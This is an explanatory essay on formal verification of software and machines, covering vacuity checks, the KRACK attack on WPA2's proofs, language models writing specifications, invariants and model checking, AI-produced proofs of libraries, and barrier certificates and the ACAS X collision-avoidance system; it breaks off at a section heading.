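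Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe testing for vacuity by looking for a stronger property that also holds. For example, replacing d > 0 with "false" in G(v > 0 → d > 0) gives the property that the robot never moves. If the model satisfies this too, the original result gives no information about how the robot behaves around people. If the model violates it, the tool returns a counterexample in which the robot moves, which is also worth examining. However, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers do not regard all the vacuities found in real projects as problems. For example, the designers may have wanted an alarm condition never to arise.

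Some formulas contain a part that has no effect in any system. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* shows that these are the formulas one can simplify without changing their meaning. For example, in "The robot is always slow, and it is slow whenever a person is near", the second clause is redundant, and finding this requires no model. The writer may have meant to allow higher speeds when nobody is near.

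Assumptions can also make a proof meaningless. Suppose the warehouse scanner never reports less than 10 centimetres, so the engineers add m ≥ 0.1 to a model that already assumes |m − d| ≤ 0.05. Together, these reasonable-looking assumptions imply d ≥ 0.05, which rules out contact, so the proof would succeed even for a robot without brakes. If assumptions contradict each other, no execution satisfies them all and every property is true. Engineers can detect a contradiction by asking the tool for a single execution that satisfies all the assumptions.

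A more general check is to break the model on purpose, for example by deleting the braking rule and running the proof again. The proof should now fail, with a counterexample in which the robot hits someone. If it still succeeds, something other than the brakes is making the formula true, as in the scanner example.

These tests help much less when the formula measures the wrong thing or omits a case, because the formula may then be true for good reasons. The A320's definition of "on the ground" relied on a proxy that failed at Warsaw. Winfield and colleagues required every robot in a swarm to have at least k neighbours, but they point out that this does not prevent the swarm from splitting into separate groups.

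People who know the application can often spot such errors from example executions, without reading any logic. Warehouse staff will object if they are shown an execution in which a parked robot lowers its rack onto a foot and told that the formula permits it. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) recommends a tool that draws a formula as a timeline for the same purpose.

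Another check is to have a second engineer write the formula from the original words, without seeing the first version. A tool can then search for an execution that satisfies one formula and violates the other. If one engineer wrote G(d > 0) and the other G(v > 0 → d > 0), the tool will find an execution in which a person walks into a parked robot, and the engineers will have to decide whether the property should forbid this. The check only finds disagreements, so it will miss a hazard that both engineers forgot, such as the falling rack.

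### KRACK: an attack that contradicted no proof

In 2017 practically all protected Wi-Fi networks used a protocol called WPA2. A device and an access point first agree on a fresh key by exchanging four messages, a step called the "four-way handshake". Each then installs the key, meaning that it starts encrypting with it. The device encrypts every message using the key and a number, which it must never use twice with the same key. Installing a key resets the number to zero. In 2005 researchers published proof sketches for the core of the handshake and judged it secure.

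In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2 without guessing any password, using what they called a key reinstallation attack, or KRACK. The attacker sits between the device and the access point and blocks the fourth message, which confirms that the device has installed the key. Without this confirmation, the access point sends its third message again, as the standard prescribes. The device then reinstalls the same key, resets the packet number to zero and encrypts new messages with numbers it has already used. The attacker can then decrypt messages and, under one of WPA2's encryption schemes, forge them in both directions.

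They stated that the attack violates neither of the properties proved earlier, that the key stays secret and that each side is who it appears to be. The attacker never learns the key. But the models behind the proofs did not define when a device installs a key, so the proofs could not rule out a second installation.

The missing requirement is easy to write once somebody has thought of it. Let use(k, n) mean that the device encrypts a message with key k and number n. Then, for every k and n,

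G(use(k, n) → X G ¬use(k, n)).

In words, the device never uses the same number twice with the same key. This is an ordinary safety property, but no one could have checked it without a model that included installation and the numbers.

Vanhoef found the problem while rereading the source code of the OpenBSD operating system for another paper, when he wondered what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice. Some users had already noticed that a common Wi-Fi program on Linux installed an all-zero key when the third message arrived again. They took this for a harmless bug, and nobody added it to a list of undesirable behaviours.

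The official repair then omitted a case, because it only prohibited devices from reinstalling a key that was already in use. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed this by making a device install a new group key, which protects broadcast messages, and then the old one again. The practical harm was small, but they concluded that "preventing key reinstallations is harder than expected" and called for a formal model of the standard.

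Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, built the first model detailed enough to show the attacks. They made the worst-case assumption that an attacker who sees two different messages encrypted with the same key and number learns the key. With two countermeasures in place, they proved that the keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates both sides. The proof took about 70 lemmas, and the hardest part was showing that no number repeats, which earlier verification attempts had ignored. When they removed the countermeasures, the attacks reappeared. This is another use of a deliberately broken model, and it is good evidence that their model can represent the hazard. One of their stated assumptions is that a device keeps track of only the latest group key, so their analysis does not cover every reinstallation of group keys.

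### Formulas written by language models

Few people have the expertise to write formulas, and researchers have tested how well language models can write them. The models do well on short, regular sentences. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that a method built on GPT-4o matched the reference formula in about 95% of cases on three academic benchmarks.

Requirements from real projects are harder to translate. Newcomb and Ochoa took 15 from software specification documents and had six models translate each one into a formula five times. The models got between 63% (GPT 5-mini) and 83% (GPT 5.2) of their formulas right at the first attempt. The errors recorded in the 450 formulas included 32 omissions of part of the requirement and 23 formulas that could be true even when the requirement was violated.

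Length did not make a requirement difficult. The worst results, 17% right at the first attempt, came from a requirement to allow manual override except under two conditions. A typical wrong answer was a formula meaning "if neither condition holds, override is allowed". This formula also lets the system allow override when one of the conditions holds, which the requirement forbids. A warehouse rule that robots may enter an aisle unless it is closed could be formalised wrongly in the same way.

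Success rates are much lower when models have to write a whole specification in TLA+, Lamport's language. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest model they tested was correct 16% of the time, or 26% when told which names to use. Changing grading choices that earlier benchmarks had left unstated lowered the success rate on one fixed set of answers from 10.0% to 1.7%. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), 25 open-weight models passed model checking in 8.6% of runs with the best of four prompting methods.

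For safety, the important case is an incorrect program. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 903 incorrect C programs and their requirements, without revealing that the programs were incorrect. A faithful specification should make verification fail, but each model produced one for only about a quarter of the programs. (The true figure may be higher for GPT-5.5, since the researchers could not classify 303 of its specifications.) More worryingly, incorrect programs passed verification against 33 specifications from GPT-5.5, 69 from DeepSeek-v4-pro and 83 from GPT-5.4-mini. Some of these specifications were too weak to expose the error, but for every model most stated the program's wrong behaviour as the requirement. A model that sees the code can therefore copy its errors into the specification, which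 then no longer serves as an independent check.

Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, and stronger models have since appeared, so current success rates are probably higher. But a verifier cannot check whether a specification is faithful to the requirement. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in order, which a program that always returns an empty list satisfies. The paper's benchmark contains 182 examples in the programming language Dafny in which the specification and the stated requirement disagree, and all 182 pass verification.

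Amster and colleagues' tool automates a form of independent rewriting. One language model translates the formal specification into plain English without access to the requirement, and another compares this translation with the requirement. They scored the tool by averaging the share of faithful specifications it accepted and the share of unfaithful ones it rejected. It scored between 87.9% and 93.1% on four formal languages, against 79.6% to 84.0% for a single model given only the two texts. When they also gave the single model a list of harmless rewordings and common errors, the tool's lead shrank to between 4 and 6 points, and in a related test with the strongest judge model it almost disappeared.

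Most of that remaining lead came from raising fewer false alarms. In the language Lean, the tool caught 88.4% of the unfaithful specifications, while the single model with the list caught 95.9%. This is a poor tradeoff for a list of hazards, because a false alarm wastes some of an engineer's time, while a missed error can leave a hazard unchecked even though the proof is valid.

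## Proving that software never reaches a bad state

Many hazards can be written as formulas of the form G ¬bad, which hold if the program can never reach a bad state. A very small system can illustrate the two main ways of proving such a formula. Its only variable, x, is a whole number from 0 to 7. It starts at 0, and each step replaces x with (x + 2) mod 8, the remainder when x + 2 is divided by 8. The claim is that x is never 3.

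One way is to list every state the system reaches. From 0 it goes to 2, 4 and 6, and then back to 0. After that it can only repeat these four states, so it never reaches 3.

The other way is to find a statement that is true at the start and that no step can make false. The statement "x is even" works because 0 is even, and adding 2 to an even number or subtracting 8 from it gives another even number. Since 3 is odd, x is never 3. The weaker statement "x is not 3" doesn't work because it allows x to be 1, and a step from 1 leads to 3. The system never reaches 1, but "x is not 3" does not exclude it.

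Here the search is as easy as the argument. If x went up to 2⁶⁴ instead of 8, the search would have to visit about nine billion billion states, but the argument about even numbers would not change.

### Inductive invariants

"x is not 3" and "x is even" are both invariants, since each is true in every state the system reaches. Only "x is even" is an inductive invariant, meaning that its truth in one state guarantees its truth in the next. To prove that a system never reaches a bad state, one needs a statement I that meets three conditions:

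1. I is true in every starting state: Init(s) → I(s).
2. No step leads from a state where I is true to one where it is false: I(s) ∧ Step(s, s′) → I(s′).
3. I is false in every bad state: I(s) → ¬Bad(s).

I is true at the start and every step preserves it, so it is true in every reachable state. No bad state satisfies I, so no bad state is reachable. As in the proof about Euclid's algorithm, each condition involves at most one step.

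An automatic solver can often check the conditions for a given I routinely, but finding I is hard. When a candidate fails condition 2, the solver returns a pair of states, such as 1 and 3, and someone has to decide whether the system can reach the first. If it can, it can also reach the second, and the program has a bug if the second state is bad. If the second state isn't bad, I is too narrow and must include it. For example, "x is less than 3" fails on the pair 2 and 4, both of which the system reaches harmlessly. If the system can't reach the first state, the usual remedy is to exclude that state from I.

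For the small system, a computer can do this without any insight. It excludes 3, then 1 because 1 leads to 3, then 7 because 7 leads to 1, then 5 because 5 leads to 7. Only 3 leads to 5, and 3 is already excluded, so the computer stops with 0, 2, 4 and 6, which are the even numbers. If x can instead be any whole number, positive or negative, and each step adds 2, the same procedure excludes 3, 1, −1, −3 and so on for ever. "x is even" still works as an invariant, but finding it requires guessing the pattern.

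If the claim is true, a suitable I exists, because the set of reachable states meets all three conditions. This helps little if you cannot describe that set in a form a solver can handle. In ordinary programs the difficulty arises at loops, each of which needs its own invariant. The language Dafny leaves much of the proof to automatic solvers, but its users still often have to supply loop invariants and other annotations themselves, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Most software developers have never learned the logic this requires.

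### Model checking as a search

Model checking automates the first method. The tool keeps a list of the states it has found, which at first contains only the starting states. It repeatedly picks an unexamined state from the list, works out every state that can come next, and adds any that are new. If it finds a bad state, it stops and traces the path back to the start, which gives the engineer a counterexample. If it examines every state on the list without finding a bad one, the list contains all the reachable states and the proof is complete. When the model has finitely many states, the search must end in one of these two ways.

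Changing the small system to (x + 2) mod 7 produces a counterexample, in which x goes from 0 to 2, 4, 6, 1 and then 3, the bad state, in five steps. The steps no longer always keep x even, because 6 + 2 is 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

A model checker can also check liveness properties. To refute "the lost robot eventually rejoins", it searches for a path on which the robot gets lost and then enters a cycle of states without rejoining. An execution that repeats this cycle forever violates the property.

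The search visits states rather than executions, which saves a lot of work. The two twenty-step processes described earlier can run in 138 billion possible orders, but each process can be at only 21 points in its program. Together they have 21 × 21 = 441 combinations of positions, so if the model records nothing else, the tool covers every order by visiting 441 states.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts. A system of n parts with k states each can have up to kⁿ states. Ten of these twenty-step processes have about 17 trillion combinations of positions, and adding a single 64-bit variable multiplies the total by up to 18 billion billion. Engineers call this state explosion, and it also affects swarms of robots.

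Tools have several ways to reduce the work. If a system has identical parts, a tool can treat states that differ only by swapping those parts as one state. It can also represent a large set of states by a formula, as "x is even" represents half of all whole numbers, and compute with the formula instead of the separate states. Such methods have made some enormous models manageable, but none prevents the explosion in the number of states in every case.

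### Searching only so far

A tool can also limit the search to executions of at most k steps. Bounded model checking writes "a bad state occurs within k steps" as a single formula:

Init(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ)).

A solver then looks for states s₀ to sₖ that make the formula true. If it finds them, they form a counterexample. If there are none, no execution reaches a bad state within k steps, but one may do so later. For the system with mod 7, a search up to four steps finds no bad state, but the fifth step leads to 3.

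The result becomes a full proof if someone can also show that every reachable state can be reached within k steps. Three steps are enough for the system with mod 8. For a program, a tool can check whether any execution repeats a loop more times than the bound allows. Loops with a small fixed limit pass this check easily, but a loop over a list with no maximum length never does.

The standard library of the programming language Rust shows how far the method can go on suitable code. Many programs depend on its roughly 34,000 functions. In November 2024 the Rust Foundation and Amazon Web Services started a contest to prove that the library is free of undefined behaviour, such as reading outside an array or using memory before anything has been stored there. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026) describes how contributors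 first wrote 725 harnesses by hand for Kani, a model checker for Rust. A harness is a small piece of code that calls a function with arbitrary inputs so that Kani can examine all of them.

Progress by hand levelled off around October 2025. AWS then built a tool that automatically generated 16,748 harnesses, of which Kani verified 11,970, or 71%. Michael Tautschnig, who wrote the article, cautions that these results are not all equally significant. A failure does not always mean a bug, because some Rust functions rely on their callers to meet certain conditions, and arbitrary inputs can break them.

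Bounded model checking suits straightforward code that makes little use of dynamically allocated memory. For data structures full of pointers, such as linked lists, contributors use VeriFast, a tool that can prove properties of structures of any size. They wrote just over 50 VeriFast proofs by hand.

### Abstraction, and the direction in which it may err

Another answer to state explosion is to prove the property for a simpler, abstract model. Suppose an engineer models only whether x is 3. The abstract model then has two states, "3" and "not 3", and it allows a step from one state to another whenever some number in the first can lead to some number in the second. Because 1 leads to 3, the abstract model allows a step from "not 3" to "3". The model checker reports this step as a counterexample.

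The tool then tries to repeat the counterexample in the original system. The only starting state is 0, which leads to 2, so the counterexample is spurious. It arose because the abstract model does not distinguish 0 from 1. The tool adds another fact, for example whether x is even. The abstract model now has three states: "even", "3" and "odd but not 3". Even numbers lead only to even numbers, so the search ends without reaching 3, and the property is true of the original system.

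This cycle of abstracting, checking, replaying and refining is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. It ends when the tool finds a real counterexample, which is a bug, or when the abstract model has no counterexamples, which gives a proof. It may also never end, for example if x can be any whole number and the tool keeps adding facts such as "x is 1", "x is −1" and "x is −3". Choosing good facts is another form of the problem of finding an invariant.

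A proof about the abstract model also holds for the original because the abstract model allows every execution the original does, and possibly more. Let M be the set of executions of the original model and M′ the set of executions that the abstract model allows, expressed in the same terms. If M ⊆ M′ and M′ ∩ A ⊆ P, then M ∩ A ⊆ P. An extra execution may violate P and cause a false alarm, but any violation in the original model also appears in the abstract one.

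By contrast, if a model leaves out some executions, any counterexample it yields is real, but finding none doesn't show that the omitted executions are safe. Bounded search and testing both have this limit. Anyone simplifying a model for a proof should therefore check that each change adds behaviour rather than removing it. A model of the warehouse robot can let people move faster than they really do and make the brakes weaker than they really are, but not the reverse.

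### What no tool can do

No tool can decide for every program whether it ever reaches a bad state. Suppose somebody had a checker that always gave the right answer, "yes" or "no". A programmer could then write a program B that runs the checker on B's own text. If the answer is "no", B goes straight to a bad state. If the answer is "yes", B stops without reaching one. The checker is wrong about B either way, so no such checker can exist. (It is not cheating to let B use its own text, since any general programming language allows a program to reconstruct it.)

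This is a variant of an argument that Alan Turing published in 1936. In 1953 Henry Rice proved a more general result, now called Rice's theorem. If a property concerns what programs compute, rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

The theorem strictly applies only to programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so an exhaustive search would eventually end. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits, which is too many to search in practice.

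The theorem still allows useful tools. One tool may always finish and never miss an error, but raise some false alarms. Another may run for ever on certain programs, or need a person to supply an invariant. All of these can prove that particular programs are safe. A tool that sometimes misses errors may be excellent at finding bugs, but it cannot prove that none remain.

People also face a limit, because in any fixed system of reliable proof rules, some safe programs have no proof of safety. If every safe program had one, a checker could run any program while searching through all possible proofs, and it would always find either a bad state or a proof. Turing's argument rules out such a checker. Engineers seldom want to build programs whose safety can't be proved, however. A programmer usually has a reason for thinking that a program works, and an invariant is often that reason stated exactly.

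### The cost of a proof

Until recently, the work needed to write proofs was a greater obstacle than any theorem. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor. Its verification took 20 person-years, and *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the proof at 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C code. That is 23 lines of proof for each line of code, and about 435 verified lines per person-year. For CompCert, a verified C compiler, Dafny's article gives a proof-to-code ratio of eight to one.

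Most of these lines were written for a proof assistant, a program in which people write proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks the proofs but doesn't have to find them. It checks every proof the same way, even if the author is unreliable.

This makes the work suitable for language models. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that it does not matter if a model invents nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again. He expected AI to make formal verification mainstream. Less than a year later, several projects had produced proofs far longer than seL4's.

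### Proofs for 123 libraries, and their exact terms

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the language model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzz test is a small program that passes a string of bytes to a library. The tester runs it with huge numbers of random or mutated strings and watches for crashes.

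The project turned such tests into theorems. A fuzz test already contains a rough specification, since the program should not crash on any input. Claude had to prove this for all inputs instead of trying some of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact property: for each of 239 fuzz tests, and for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. An assertion is a condition that programmers write into the code because they expect it to always hold at that point. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs.

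Claude wrote the proofs in the proof assistant Rocq, whose kernel checked them. The work took a few weeks. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, including about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

The theorems are about compiled programs, so an error by the compiler cannot slip in between the proof and the code. Their other terms are narrower:

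| Term of the theorem | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| 239 fuzz tests | Library functions that these tests never call |
| Inputs under 64 megabytes | Crashes on larger inputs |
| One thread | Errors that need two threads running at once |
| Programs compiled for RISC-V processors, with all library code built in | Versions compiled for other processors, or loading libraries as they start |
| A fixed amount of memory | Behaviour when more or less memory is available |
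| A model of Linux and the processor | Hardware faults, and any mistake in the model |

Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's remark that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different version of the basic C library. The theorems do not apply to their copies, which come from much the same source code but are different sequences of instructions.

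In some cases Claude had to repair the code first, so the theorem applies only to the repaired version, and older versions still have the bug. OpenNET reports hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for fuzz tests that it could not prove, so the 239 are the successes from a larger number of attempts.

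The difference between this project and seL4 is therefore smaller than the figures of a few weeks and 20 person-years suggest. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel's code does what its specification requires. Most of the new theorems only rule out crashes, so a library that turned every photograph into a black square without crashing could satisfy them. In one case, Claude did prove something closer to full correctness, that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard. The project is still a large advance, because proofs of this kind had required more work than anyone could devote to ordinary libraries.

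### Closer to the programs people run

Leip's own project, by the security firms Zellic and V12, targets the more common x86 processors and glibc, the C library that most Linux systems use, both of which make proofs harder. Before a simple C program begins its own work, glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as the C library in the RISC-V proofs. One function that compares two pieces of text takes 316 instructions in the version that glibc uses on the test machine, compared with 14 in the simpler library.

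The resulting theorem covers a small program's run "end to end", from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. Every run that reaches the program's main function ends in the specified way, but the theorem allows a run to crash or get stuck before that, during glibc's start-up. It also assumes one specific processor, a kernel that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference with the process.

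Google DeepMind has proved stronger properties for Signal, the encrypted messaging service. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about unmodified Signal code compiled for ARM processors. The properties include authentication and forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages. The proof covers a small test program for sessions and messages between two people, and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that this is only part of Signal's library.

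The 6.5 million lines depend on about 26,000 lines that specify the properties and define what each ARM instruction does. People can skip the proofs because the checker has verified them, but no proof checks those 26,000 lines, and a mistake in them could make a theorem mean something other than its readers think. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and the choice of abstractions.

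A model written by AI needs checking as well. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy functions from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into the proof language Lean and prove theorems about the copies. Lean checks the theorems, but it cannot check that a copy behaves like the original C code. Andrews and Zhang rely on tests with tens of thousands of inputs and on review by a second agent for that. So far 4,071 functions have passed, and about 16% of CPython is done. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Those bugs are real even if the copies are inaccurate, but the theorems apply to CPython only as far as the tests can be trusted.

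### A camera driver in Linux

The Linux kernel's USB camera driver is an example of where the effort goes now. When a camera is plugged in, it sends a block of bytes that describes its video formats. The driver reads the block twice, first to count the entries and set aside memory, then to write the entries into that memory. In a vulnerability known as CVE-2024-53104, the second reading could write entries that the first had not counted, running past the end of the memory. Attackers used this vulnerability to help unlock phones.

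A simplified version of the safety argument needs the same kind of strengthening as "x is not 3". Let N be the number of entries there is room for, and w the number written so far. The bad states are those with w > N. The statement w ≤ N is not inductive, because if w = N and another entry follows, the next step makes it false. Let c be the number of entries the counting code would find in the bytes still to be read. The stronger statement w + c ≤ N is true at the start, when w = 0 and c = N. Writing an entry raises w by one and lowers c by one, provided both readings agree on what an entry is. Since c is never negative, w never exceeds N. In the vulnerable code the two readings disagreed, so w could rise while c stayed the same, and condition 2 fails at that step.

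In *Hardening Linux's C Code*, Klaus (2026) describes how her team at the company Runtime Verification rewrote this code in Rust, using language models at every step, and ran the old and new versions on the same inputs. After some corrections, 54,019 runs showed no difference. The team then translated the Rust version into Lean and proved that it never causes undefined behaviour, whatever the camera sends, and that the first reading never counts fewer entries than the second one writes.

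In August 2026 the team still had one theorem to finish, which states that the new code never halts with an error on a well-formed description. The proof mainly lacked an invariant relating the code's position in the bytes to the structure of the description. Finding the right way to reason about loops had taken the most time. An AI prover helped unexpectedly by refuting the team's first version of the counting theorem. That version put no limit on a running total, which could therefore overflow, although the theorem had seemed obviously true.

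Comparing the two versions also led the team to an error that neither theorem rules out. The kernel calculates the size of a video frame by multiplying the bits per pixel by the width and height and dividing by 8, and the product has to fit into 32 bits. If a camera reports 16 bits per pixel and a picture of 16,384 by 16,384 pixels, the product is exactly 2³², which wraps round to 0. The kernel then records a frame size of zero, and video setup fails. This causes no memory error, because the code that copies the frames uses the amount of memory actually allocated. Both versions computed the same wrong frame size, so comparing their outputs could not reveal the error. The team found it only when they looked at the size itself, ten days after somebody else had reported it.

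## Proving safety for moving machines and learned controllers

A program changes state in separate steps, so a proof can deal with one step at a time. A moving vehicle has no next state, because between any two positions it passes through infinitely many others, and it could hit something at any of them. Engineers describe such motion with differential equations, which give the rate at which each quantity changes. If a computer steers the vehicle, the model also has to include the computer's decisions, which it makes at separate moments. A model that combines continuous motion with these separate decisions is called a hybrid system.

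Most research on verifying robots avoids this difficulty. Of the 181 papers reviewed in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025), 117 model the robot as jumping from state to state, and only 12 use differential equations.

### Over-estimating where a machine can go

The reachable set contains every state a machine can get to from its possible starting states, often within a given time. Nobody can compute this set exactly for most equations of motion, so tools compute a larger set that certainly contains it. As with the abstract models used for software, the machine is proved safe if the larger set contains no unsafe state. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the machine may not be able to reach that state.

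Suppose two robots drive in line, 10 metres apart, at the same constant speed, so the gap between them never changes. The speed is unknown but lies between 1 and 2 metres per second. After 12 seconds the rear robot is between 12 and 24 metres from where it started, and the front robot is between 22 and 34 metres from the same point. A tool that stores only a separate range for each robot cannot rule out that the rear one is at 24 metres and the front one at 22, which would mean they had collided. A tool that also records that the front robot is always 10 metres ahead can prove that they never collide, but recording such relations takes more computation.

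The set must also cover the moments between calculations, or the tool could miss a robot hitting a person. Tools therefore divide time into short slices and compute, for each slice, a set containing every state the machine could be in during it. Each calculation starts from the over-estimate for the previous slice, so the errors add up. Over a long period, the set may grow until it overlaps a hazard that the machine would never come near.

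### Barrier certificates and a vehicle that has to stop

A barrier certificate makes it unnecessary to compute the reachable set. It is a function B that gives a number for every state and meets three conditions:

1. B is at most 0 in every starting state.
2. B is above 0 in every unsafe state.
3. B never increases along the motion: dB/dt ≤ 0.

These conditions make "B ≤ 0" an inductive invariant, but they limit B's rate of change instead of its change over a single step. B starts at or below 0 and cannot rise, so the machine never enters an unsafe state. Checking the conditions doesn't require solving the equations of motion, and the result holds for all time.

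Consider a vehicle that approaches a stationary obstacle at position D. Let x be the vehicle's position, v its speed and b its deceleration when braking. Let s be the part of its reaction time that remains, during which it carries on at constant speed. A suitable function is

B = x + v·s + v²/(2b) − D.

The first three terms add up to the position where the vehicle will stop, so B is negative if that position is short of the obstacle. If the vehicle has passed D, B is above 0, because v·s and v²/(2b) are never negative. As the vehicle moves, x grows at rate v. The term v·s shrinks at the same rate while the vehicle is still reacting, and v²/(2b) does so while it brakes. B therefore stays constant, which satisfies the third condition.

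At 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the vehicle travels 5 metres before it brakes and 10 metres while braking. If it starts reacting to every obstacle from at least 15 metres away, B starts at or below 0, and the proof shows that the vehicle never hits an obstacle.

On a wet floor the deceleration may be only 2.5. The term v²/(2b), which still contains the old value of b, then shrinks by only v/2 each second while x grows by v, so B rises and the third condition fails. The vehicle needs 5 + 20 = 25 metres to stop. If it follows the 15-metre rule, it hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes stronger braking than the vehicle has on this floor.

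B only gets smaller if the brakes are stronger than the proof assumes, so engineers can use the lowest deceleration they expect, here 2.5. The machine then reacts 10 metres earlier than necessary on a dry floor.

Finding a suitable B is much harder for a drone or a power grid. One approach is to train a neural network to serve as B. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British research programme, Ammann calls such neural certificates promising because checking one takes far less work than finding it. But training only produces a candidate, which must still be shown to meet the conditions in every state, including those that did not occur in training.

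### ACAS X: what was proved and what the tables contained

ACAS X is a collision avoidance system for aircraft, developed under the FAA, the US aviation regulator. It advises pilots on their vertical speed, for example "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It has to keep other aircraft out of a puck-shaped zone that extends 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically from the pilot's own aircraft. Here, "collision" means entering this zone.

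The designers computed the rules for these advisories rather than writing them by hand. They built a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, assigned a large penalty to collisions and a small one to advisories, and had a computer produce a table of scores for each advisory in about 648 billion situations. In flight, the system interpolates between the table's entries and chooses the advisory with the best score.

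In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) considered a direct proof about the table intractable, so they worked out where the other aircraft can safely be for each advisory. If the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, a compliant pilot must at least accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity until the aircraft reaches that rate, then hold it. Every permitted path lies on or above this slowest climb, so the other aircraft is safe if it is below or to the side of every puck along it. This over-estimates the reachable set, and the shape is simple enough to write as a formula, L.

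*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which uses the result to test a method for adapting old proofs, gives a compact version of the theorem. With words in place of some symbols, it is

(start ∧ L) → [((new advisory; ?L ∪ no change); acceleration; motion)∗] no collision.

The square brackets mean "after every possible run of". In each round, the system either issues a new advisory, which must satisfy L, or keeps the old one. The pilot then chooses any acceleration that complies, and the aircraft move. The asterisk means there can be any number of rounds. The theorem covers infinitely many flight paths, and it holds for any pilot who complies, not just one who follows the slowest permitted climb.

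Jeannin and colleagues checked the proof with KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for hybrid systems. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the proof took hundreds of hours of human interaction, and presents a way to derive explicit formulas for such regions automatically.

The theorem assumes that the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed and that the aircraft with ACAS X does not turn. A fuller version allows the pilot a delay before complying, normally up to five seconds. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) later treated the two pilots as players in a game, each deciding independently.

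None of this shows that ACAS X issues only advisories that satisfy L. To find out, Jeannin and colleagues compared the table with their formulas, which took about eight days on ten 48-core computers. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the safety condition although another advisory would have met it. They called a state unresolvable if no advisory met it. They repeated the comparison with 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration, which gave these ranges:

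| | Pilot follows the advisory forever | System may correct it once |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 14.8 to 15.5 billion | 32 to 899 million |
| Unresolvable states | 10.4 to 13.5 billion | 11.0 to 14.2 billion |

Many counterexamples are harmless because the condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary. ACAS X often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens it later, which is why the numbers fall sharply in the right-hand column.

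Others are real faults. In one, the two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second. The other aircraft is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute, while the aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. If both continue, the ACAS X aircraft will be more than 500 feet above the other when they pass. But the table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off and gets no further advice, the aircraft pass about 30 feet apart 20 seconds later. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulations and was correcting it.

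In another case, the pilot's aircraft is descending, a second aircraft 300 feet above it is descending faster, and the system advises the pilot to maintain the descent. By the time the pilot can respond to a second advisory, even the strongest one cannot prevent the collision, though an immediate instruction to climb would have.

In an earlier comparison, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) reported in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that, if the pilot took three seconds to respond, 97.7% of the table's points were "safe or unresolvable" and the other 2.3% were counterexamples. The 97.7% includes states in which no advisory could be proved safe, so it is not the share of safe advice.

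Both comparisons checked only the points stored in the table and assumed that the aircraft's positions were known exactly. Between two stored points, interpolation can produce an advisory that neither point has, so Jeannin and colleagues describe the comparison as a thorough test rather than a verification. They did verify the regions, and the comparison gave the designers a list of specific faults to investigate.

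### A neural network as a set of constraints

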